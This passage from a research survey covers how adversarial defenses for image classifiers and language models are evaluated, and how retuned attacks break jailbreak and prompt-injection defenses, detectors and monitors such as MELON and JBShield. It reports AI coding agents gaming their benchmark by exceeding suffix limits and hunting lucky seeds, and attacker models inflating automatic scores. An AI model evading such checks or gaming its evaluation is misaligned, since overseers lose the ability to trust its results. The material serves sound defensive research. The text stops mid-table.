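An adaptive attack that is poorly tuned or stopped too early can make a defense look much more robust than it is, as happened with an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks. Its designers reported 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD at a smaller budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced accuracy to 7%. A different algorithm reduced it to 5%, then to zero after a few repeats.

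We can apply the full accounting from the start of this report to mixup inference, which blends the input with random other images and averages the classifier's outputs. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. With the defense, it scored 63.4% against an attack that ignored the blending, so the reported gain was 20.9 points. The designers also tried an adaptive attack, which reduced accuracy to about 57%, but they averaged finished adversarial examples that had each come from a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. Of the reported gain, 1.4 points remained and the other 19.5 were an artifact.

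Most of the thirteen defenses added no robustness, but a few retained some. Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's underlying classifier alone and could not push its accuracy below 10%, apparently because it had learned more robust features from the damaged images in its training. Another defense used adversarially trained detectors, and its designers seemed to have done everything right. Better-chosen attack objectives still cut the accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. Further steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, which suggests that the remaining robustness is real.

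Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Every robust accuracy figure therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill and patience. A defense's designers are also poorly placed to evaluate it, because they have the least reason to keep trying after the first attack fails.

### Moving images back toward the training data

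Some defenses deliberately shift the distribution of the classifier's inputs. They assume that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of images the classifier was trained on, so they try to move every input back before classifying it. Researchers call this purification. PixelDefend was an early version, and most recent ones use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures in small steps. The defender adds noise to the input, has the diffusion model remove it, and classifies the result. There must be enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, but not so much that it destroys the picture.

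Chen, Yan and Dong (2023), in *Adversarial defense based on distribution transfer*, explicitly treat adversarial examples as an extreme case of unfamiliar data. They report 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and say that the defense withstands attackers who know about it.

Athalye and colleagues had already found a flaw in the premise. They studied a defense that maps each digit image to the nearest image its generator can produce, and found images that the generator could produce but the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of that defense would return such an image unchanged. Purification removes what is improbable, so an attacker can still look for mistakes among probable images.

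It was hard to measure how much this matters for diffusion models, because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step and the intermediate results fill a computer's memory. DiffPure, the best-known of these defenses, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% against attacks that approximated the gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and calculated the gradient directly through that. In the paper's tests, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the original kind of gradient to 46.8% with the new one. The accuracy of three other purification defenses fell from 76% to 24%, 67% to 33%, and 47% to zero.

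The weaker figures for those three came from BPDA, the repair that had broken PixelDefend in 2018. Against DiffPure, BPDA left accuracy at 81%. Five years after its introduction, evaluators were treating it as the strongest available attack on defenses even when they could have obtained better gradients. An attack that is adaptive for one generation of defenses can be close to a fixed attack for the next. AutoAttack, a popular bundle of four attacks, left DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6%, which was also far above the accuracy left by PGD with averaged gradients.

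Later evaluators computed exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass, which takes more time but little memory. With this method, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, using 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found 45.7%, or 42.8% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image. Accuracy was only 6% to 8% for purification with an energy-based model, an older kind of generator.

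DiffPure's accuracy under attack was about 25 points lower than reported, but still about 45%, whereas an undefended classifier's would be almost zero. The three evaluations' results were within about a point of each other, which is encouraging. But all three used PGD-style searches with averaged gradients, and a different kind of attack might lower the accuracy further.

Randomness makes even these figures somewhat uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues found a random defense that mislabeled unattacked images 5% to 10% of the time. With enough tries, an attacker who counts any error as a success will beat such a defense without altering the image. Du and colleagues therefore save the final images and test them again. The number of purifications also affects measured accuracy. When they retested an earlier attack on DiffPure, accuracy was 55.5% with one purification per image and 61.6% with 50.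 *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% on 64 images for a weaker diffusion defense with nine steps, and notes that the defense's own variation can cause errors. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the right treatment of randomness as a matter of debate. It seems to depend on the application, since attackers benefit from chance errors only if they can resubmit an image repeatedly.

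Evaluations of new purification defenses still vary in strength. *NADD* (2026) uses averaged gradients and Lee and Kim's shortened denoising process, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) sensibly removes all randomness from the defense, but it measures white-box robustness with BPDA, using up to 200 steps. Taking more steps does not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction. Because BPDA overestimated DiffPure's robustness by so much, *PurSAMERE*'s claim to beat existing purification methods needs a test with exact gradients.

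### Warning signs, and why their absence proves little

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

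None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box attack using adversarial examples made for another model, so the white-box attack had to be defective. The error-correcting defense's reported accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every picture into the same gray square, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than about 10% of identical squares right. The designers had interpreted the same results as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell as the allowed change grew.

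Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began treating a clean result as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. This defense shows none of the five symptoms. They adversarially trained networks with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, the plain network had a robust accuracy of 50.9% under PGD, and a version with noise had 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, more than 6 points below the plain network's.

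Noise of this kind probably passes the checklist because it degrades the gradient without destroying it. PGD still makes progress, so more steps and larger budgets still help, though less than they should. The checklist can miss a weak attack because it detects only attacks that are failing badly. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the test but caution that even this may not catch everything.

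### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the defense. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then check whether the evaluator's attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Sample random variants of the image, some well inside the attacker's budget and at least one at its edge.
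2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to answer "0" for the original and the inner variants and "1" for those at the edge.
3. Run the original attack from the unaltered image. Every edge variant is a valid adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
4. Give random guessing about as many tries, to make sure the task is not too easy.

They applied this test to thirteen published defenses, all with flawed evaluations, and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images to pass. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed. Two of the defenses had not been broken before. For one, the original attack found the planted example 4% of the time because a coding error changed the network's behavior during the attack. After the error was fixed and the attack was given more steps, it found the planted example every time, and the defense's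 real accuracy dropped from 60% to 1% or less. The other defense included a detector that its designers' attack had ignored. An attack that took the detector into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to push the classifier away from its original answer rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes turned wrong answers into right ones. In the other, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test could not distinguish weak attacks from strong ones. A planted example may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the test needs reworking for defenses without a standard last layer.

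Still, planting a known adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it seems to me the most useful idea in the image literature for judging a failed attack. Chemists run a known positive sample alongside an unknown one for the same reason. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the real defense is almost no evidence that the defense works.

### Adversarial training

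Adversarial training goes back further than most of these defenses and has held up better. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Formally, training looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where δ is the attacker's change to the image and ε is the budget. The inner maximization is an attack, usually several steps of PGD. The outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever that attack finds.

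In adversarial training, the developer attacks the new model each time the weights change, so training uses adaptive attacks throughout. This order matters because a model can't lower its loss for long just by defeating earlier adversarial examples. The defense also has no separate component for an attacker to remove or approximate. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the best-known version, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% with perturbations of up to 0.031, and they could not invalidate the claims made for it.

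Adversarial training protects a model only as well as the attack used during training allows. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the training had used a weak attack, and a better one cut accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with plain adversarial training keeps over 40%. k-Winners-Take-All fell from 50% to 0.16%. In each case, the added defense masked gradients, which weakened the attack used for training and left the model less robust than it would have been without that defense.

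Even when done well, adversarial training leaves about half the attacks on CIFAR-10 successful. It mainly protects against the kind of change used in training, so a model trained against small changes to every pixel gets limited protection from other kinds. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Popovic and colleagues' networks without noise, doubling the maximum change allowed in training from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced that accuracy from 82.9% to 78.1%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly with model size and concludes that no current defense combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

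Adversarially trained models also share weaknesses. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples on small models and tested them on larger ones, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets kept 48% accuracy when the examples came from standard models, but only 13% when they came from other adversarially trained models. An evaluator who used only examples from standard models would have missed most of this vulnerability.

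## Retuned attacks on language-model defenses

For several years, designers of language-model defenses tested them by replaying published jailbreaks or by running an algorithm such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers were doing a decade earlier. In an October 2025 study that later appeared at USENIX Security, they re-evaluated twelve language-model defenses. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had led similar re-evaluations of image defenses.

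### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score them by running them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, and start again.

GCG fits this description and uses a gradient to produce the candidates. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense because they find gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

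The second version of the attack uses reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the system's reply and a score, and tries again, five times per session. It gets 32 sessions for each target, and training then adjusts its weights to favor attacks that scored well. It also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

The third version is an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts based on how the system responded to them, a second model grades each new attempt from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. The grades distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which a simple record of success or failure would not. The search stops after 800 queries.

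The fourth version is people, whom Nasr and colleagues recruited through a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

An attacker can learn to raise an automatic score without beating the defense. Against one defense, the attacking model did this by repeating the target phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked by hand every attack scored as successful. This removes false successes but does not recover real ones that the grader missed, so the remaining errors probably make the defenses look slightly better than they are.

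### Twelve defenses

Most of the prompt-injection defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and travel while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. AgentDojo includes a fixed attack. The jailbreak defenses were tested on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Family | Defense | What it does | Fixed or weaker attacks | Retuned attacks |
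|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal states that lead to harmful text | 4–10% | 100% |
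| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a separate data field | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | The same approach | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | The same approach, with training to reduce false alarms | 0% | 71% |
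| Filter | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a hidden code word after reading the input | near 0% | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The rates for Spotlighting, sandwiching and the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Without a defense, that model's rates were 30% under the fixed attack and 100% under search. MELON's rates are for Llama 3.3 70B, which had rates of 35% and 100% without a defense. The low figures for Circuit Breakers, Meta SecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their designers. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Data Sentinel's 80% is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, about as high as without the defense.

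PIGuard did best, with 29 points of gain surviving. But an agent behind PIGuard completed only 39% of ordinary user tasks, compared with 74% for the undefended agent, so some of that gain may come from blocking text indiscriminately. An agent behind Protect AI's filter also completed 39%, and that filter stopped far fewer attacks. The planted text that got past the filters often looked like routine office business, so a filter that sees it without context can hardly flag it without also flagging legitimate messages.

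The fixed attack is a poor measure even of undefended models. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added any defense to GPT-5 Mini, run the benchmark and reported a perfect score.

### When the successful attacks stay the same

The clearest sign of an artifact is that Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with prompting defenses such as Spotlighting and the types that succeeded without them. Familiar disguises still worked, such as presenting the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task. If Spotlighting had made a model check where an instruction came from, successful attacks would have had to get around that check and would have looked different.

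The defenses also barely increased the number of queries the attacker needed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically took 13 queries to find its first success without a defense and 14 with either Spotlighting or sandwiching.

GPT-5 Mini fits this account less well. Search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, the drop from 75% to 47% is too large to attribute to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise success rates on this model. They may be right, but Spotlighting did give it some protection in their tests.

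MELON differs because it forced attackers to change what they wrote. In its second run, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action again, that action probably came from planted text rather than the user. This is a reasonable test of whether an action is authorized. Without any information about MELON, the search attack got past it in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 because it happened to find text that worked only in the first run. When the attacker also had the paper and the code, it soon began writing conditional instructions that applied during the user's real task but not during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

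These two figures also help answer the complaint that adaptive evaluations give attackers too much knowledge. Knowing the design added 19 points to the success rate, but an attacker without that knowledge already succeeded three times out of four. The complaint is stronger for the filters, because the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would seldom see.

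### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised the text. They did not know whether a defense was in place. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program outperformed the other two.

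The contest also included paired challenges that used the same task and model, one with a defense and one without. The success rate per submission was often higher with the defense. With PromptGuard, it rose on five of six models, including from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter that only blocks things can't help an attacker, so the contestants or their habits must have differed between the two challenges. Perhaps they reused text that had already worked. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a defense protects. MELON still stands out because its rate fell on five of six models, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on one.

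### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power, as cryptographers do, and deliberately do not ask how hard each defense is to break. They argue that a defense should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

The attacks in this study needed few queries, which weakens the reasonable objection that real attackers have limited budgets. Across all the models and defenses on AgentDojo, the median number of queries needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they somewhat understate the effort.

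Queries account for only part of the computation an attack needs. The search attack also needs a large model to write the text for each query and another to grade it, and the reinforcement-learning attack has to train a model as well. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues argue that comparing success rates at a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as if they needed the same amount of computation, when the amounts can differ by orders of magnitude. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attacker uses, which would better measure whether a broken defense still slows attackers down.

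So far, only query counts are available. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attacker queries from 13 to 46. Meta SecAlign, a further-trained version of Llama 3.3, had a median of 37, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 itself. An extra 20 or 30 queries would make little difference to an automated attacker, but they could matter if a service suspends accounts after a few suspicious inputs.

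### Circuit Breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) made one of the more ambitious claims for a defense. They argued that training against known attacks only teaches a model about those attacks, but that any attack, known or not, has to put the model into the internal states that produce harmful text. If training disrupts those states, it should not matter how the attacker reached them.

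The training uses two sets of text, harmful examples x and ordinary examples y, and compares the activations h of the new model with those of the original:

loss = a · max(0, cos(h_new(x), h_old(x))) + b · ‖h_new(y) − h_old(y)‖.

The first term pushes the new model's activations on harmful text toward a right angle with the old ones, so that the model tends to stop partway through its output or write nonsense. The second term keeps its activations on ordinary text close to the old ones. Early in training almost all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two weights are equal.

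On Llama 3 8B, the defense cut the average attack success rate over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. Some of the attacks used gradients from the defended model, so this was a more serious test than replaying old prompts. One was an embedding attack, which adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model rather than the words themselves. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral 7B.

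Those low figures were suspicious, because an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed unless something is masking the gradients. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) made three changes to the attack without tuning any of them. A different update rule and a more sensible starting text raised the success rates to 51.7% on Llama 3 and 57.2% on Mistral. Collecting 20 replies over the course of each attack, instead of one, then raised both rates to 100%.

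The last change gives the attacker more chances, which always raises the success rate. The grader also made mistakes. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies marked as failures and found that three were successes, and among 20 marked as successes they found one mistake. The larger problem is that their attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary models. It refutes the original figures, but an attack that always succeeds can't show how much Circuit Breakers helps against weaker attackers. Zou and colleagues had already called the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it mainly concerns models whose weights are public.

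The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues closes most of that gap because it writes ordinary text. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. An undefended model could not do worse, so none of the defense's gain remains against this attacker. The flaw in the original argument was probably the assumption that training on a set of examples would reach all the internal states from which a model can write harmful text.

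### JBShield and its repair

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built *JBShield*, which reads a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. They found that a model's activations often indicate that a request is harmful even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. JBShield scores how far a prompt's activations lie along a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, and along a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The detector flags a prompt if both scores are high, and a second component then strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal inside the model.

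The defense cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across five models and nine attacks. Its designers also reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG on Llama 3 8B. In principle, the defense is a strong candidate for a genuine safety check, because one of its two scores is supposed to measure harm.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found no detailed description or code for that adaptive attack, so they built their own with full access to the model and the detector. Their first version only weakened the model's tendency to refuse. JBShield caught nearly all of the results, and 6 of 98 suffixes both evaded it and got a harmful answer. A version that only lowered the toxic score reached 50%. Their final attack combined the two aims and reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the second component.

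These percentages count only the requests for which the search produced a suffix. Out of all 100 requests, the final attack and the version that only lowered the toxic score each beat the detector on 47, so the combination added less than the percentages suggest. For comparison, ordinary GCG succeeded on 44.5% of requests against undefended Llama 3 8B in Zou and colleagues' tests, which used different requests and a different judge.

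All the final suffixes still had a high jailbreak score, but they got through because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, and the attack had lowered the toxic score. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt did not help much, as the attack's success rate stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%. An attacker can evidently lower a model's internal harm signal and still get the harmful answer.

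Derya and Sunar then proposed a repair. Their detector measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. This gives 15 numbers, f. It then computes the distance from f to the typical values for a group of known prompts,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the group's average and Σ describes how its values vary together. It does this for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags anything that is far from both. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal prompts, it caught all 164 suffixes from their own attack.

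This detector is designed to let plain harmful requests through, since the model should refuse them anyway. It resembles a perplexity filter for activations, because it flags prompts for being strange, not for being harmful. Like perplexity filters, it is weak against fluent attacks, and it caught only 58% of the fluent prompts from PAIR.

Derya and Sunar also attacked the repair, with full knowledge of how it works. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed an average of 515 steps, compared with 40 for the attack on JBShield. Their explanation is that the attacker has to look like a harmless prompt and suppress refusal, and these two aims pull the activations in opposite directions.

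That is plausible, but 7% is probably an underestimate. Most attempts reached the 600-step limit. The attack had a setting that balances evasion against suppressing refusal, and the lowest value tried in a pilot worked best, so an even lower one might work better. The retuning also covered only suffix attacks, although PAIR's prompts already evaded the detector 42% of the time without retuning. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

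### More tries or better tries

An attacker who can read activations is a worst case. Most attackers see only the model's replies and have to learn what they can from its refusals. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set language models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or to approve a paper based on forged reviews. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and kept its memory between them, while the defending model started afresh each time.

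In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% and were still rising.

Repetition alone could explain much of this. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries. So Jain, Hartmann and Li ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 tries. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers who could not. At least in those scenarios, the attackers were learning from the defender.

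They also saved 62 winning sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. Once saved, an adaptive attack becomes a fixed one, with the usual weaknesses of fixed attacks. Transfer between models also depended on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

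One of their experiments complicates the verdict on prompting defenses. They added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it, then let the attacker adapt. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 across six scenarios. In the two scenarios that relied on fabricated authority, successes fell from 23 to 0 out of 90. In the scenario with a secret password, where the paragraph was irrelevant, they stayed at 18 out of 45. This pattern would be expected if the model was following the instruction. However, the attacker had only fifteen rounds, while the searches that defeated Spotlighting and sandwiching could use up to 800 queries.

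### Attack algorithms from AI agents

Retuning an attack has usually taken an expert days or weeks, which is one reason designers skip it. *Claudini* (2026) describes a partial exception to Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that the job can't be automated. The researchers gave AI coding agents 33 published GCG-type attack algorithms, the results of each and a fixed computing budget, and asked for a better algorithm. An agent would write a new algorithm, run it, study the result and revise, repeating the cycle about 100 times.

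The first target was an open guard model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The agent developed its algorithm on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested the algorithm on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of them past the guard model. Two separate runs by Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 75% and 80% past it.

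The second target was Meta SecAlign. The agents developed their algorithms without seeing this defense, working instead on three unrelated models that they tried to make output random strings. The researchers then used the algorithms to optimize suffixes on the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, where the goal was to make it write "Hacked" in place of an answer. The best algorithms succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. A designer who had tested only with published algorithms would have concluded that Meta SecAlign stops 18% of attacks, although it stopped none of those optimized with the agents' best algorithms.

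The agents mostly recombined existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. They also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began making the suffix longer than allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its score on the training request but not on the held-out requests, which are used to detect such gains.

*Claudini* argues that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum expected of a new defense. That seems fair, now that such attacks take so little labor. But these algorithms need the model's weights and search for suffixes, so a defense could withstand them simply by filtering gibberish and still fail against a persuasive paragraph.

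### SecOPD

Meta SecAlign has now failed against three retuned attacks. The third is in *SecOPD*, by Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped design Meta SecAlign. The team thinks the defense's training signal was too coarse. Meta SecAlign learns from pairs of complete answers, one that ignores the planted instruction and one that obeys it. But a model often answers the user's question and then adds what the attacker wanted, and comparing whole answers does not identify which words were at fault.

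SecOPD gives a verdict on every token. The model in training reads an input with a planted instruction and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same input without the planted instruction and rates each token z of that answer:

score(z) = log p_original(z | clean input) − log p_trained(z | attacked input),

where both probabilities also take into account the answer so far. A token that only makes sense because of the planted instruction is improbable given the clean input, so it gets a low score and training discourages it. The planted instructions in training are simple and fixed.

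For the main test, Peng and colleagues used PISmith, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defended model. An attack counts as successful if any of ten tries works. All the models in the comparison start from Qwen3.6-27B.

| Attack | No defense | Meta SecAlign | Reinforcement learning on whole answers | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
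| Basic adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The "basic adaptive" row shows that an attack labeled adaptive can still be weak. This attack adapts by imitating the markers Qwen uses to separate messages, but it did worse against Meta SecAlign than the fixed attacks. An evaluator who stopped at this attack would have reported a 5.5% success rate under adaptive attack, when the true rate is at least 94%.

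SecOPD's surviving gain against PISmith is 88.9 points, and its average score on seven tests of ordinary usefulness is 88.1%, the same as the undefended model's. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models each confirmed it three times. This strict grading can't explain SecOPD's low attack success rate, because the undefended model's rate was 97.9% under the same grading. The result is a little surprising because Nasr and colleagues conclude from the image literature that only training against attacks optimized during training gives real robustness, and SecOPD was not trained that way.

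It may be too early to tell whether the model is robust. Its designers ran these tests themselves, with one strong type of attack, and they say that future attacks may break it. PISmith uses only the model's replies, and nobody has yet tried an optimizer like *Claudini*'s on the published weights. The 4.7% for agents that use tools comes from a fixed attack on AgentDojo. Meta SecAlign had scored 2% on the same benchmark before a search attack raised that to 96%.

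## Control experiments with harmless requests and sham defenses

Retuning an attack shows how much of a defense's gain remains, but not what caused the gain. A safety prompt puts several things before a request: extra words, a stern tone, an instruction to refuse and a description of what counts as harmful. An evaluator can separate their effects by replaying the same attacks while changing one part of the prompt at a time.

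The evaluator can also keep the defense in place and send harmless requests, to see whether some of the drop in attack success comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, compared 28 defenses, made up of 13 single methods and 15 combinations, on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each request and used the probability of the "refuse" option as the refusal probability, p. From this they calculated two measures:

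- Mean shift = average p with the defense − average p without it
- Distance change = Dist(harmful, harmless) with the defense − Dist(harmful, harmless) without it

The mean shift is calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. Dist measures how far apart the two distributions of p are. One option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap.

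When a defense raises p for both harmful and harmless requests, Long and colleagues call it a safety shift, whether or not the gap between the two widens. When a defense widens the gap, they call it harmfulness discrimination. The table shows the pattern for each family of single defenses. Its last two columns give the model's actual refusals on 196 harmful and 240 harmless requests from MOSSBench, a set of image-and-text requests.

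| Family | What it does | Pattern in p | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – | 30% | 4% |
| System reminders | Add a safety prompt or examples of refusals | Safety shift | 34–52% | 3–8% |
| Model optimization | Trains the model further or changes how it picks words | Safety shift | 39–49% | 5–12% |
| Query refactoring | Has the model first describe the image or state the request's intention | Harmfulness discrimination | 26–45% | 3–11% |
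| Noise injection | Randomly alters the text or image | Little change | 28–34% | 3–6% |

Noise did little because these requests contain no brittle strings for it to break, unlike the suffixes that SmoothLLM stops.

The labels in the third column match the actual refusals only loosely. With two of the three query-refactoring methods, the model refused slightly fewer harmful requests than it did undefended. Across defenses, the rank correlation between refusals predicted from p and actual refusals was only 0.59. Long and colleagues caution that nobody has validated p as a measure of the model's real tendency to refuse. The harmless requests in the main analysis also came from a different source than the harmful ones, so a defense could have separated the two groups by format. However, the same patterns appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, on another set of requests.

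### Two defenses with the same attack success rate

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, provides a way to separate the two effects using ordinary refusal rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

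d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means more willingness to refuse. The formulas assume that every request gets a score, that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model refuses everything above a cutoff.

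Here is an invented example in which two defenses cut attack success from 60% to 20%:

| | Attacks that succeed | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60% | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Defense A | 20% | 80% | 29% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
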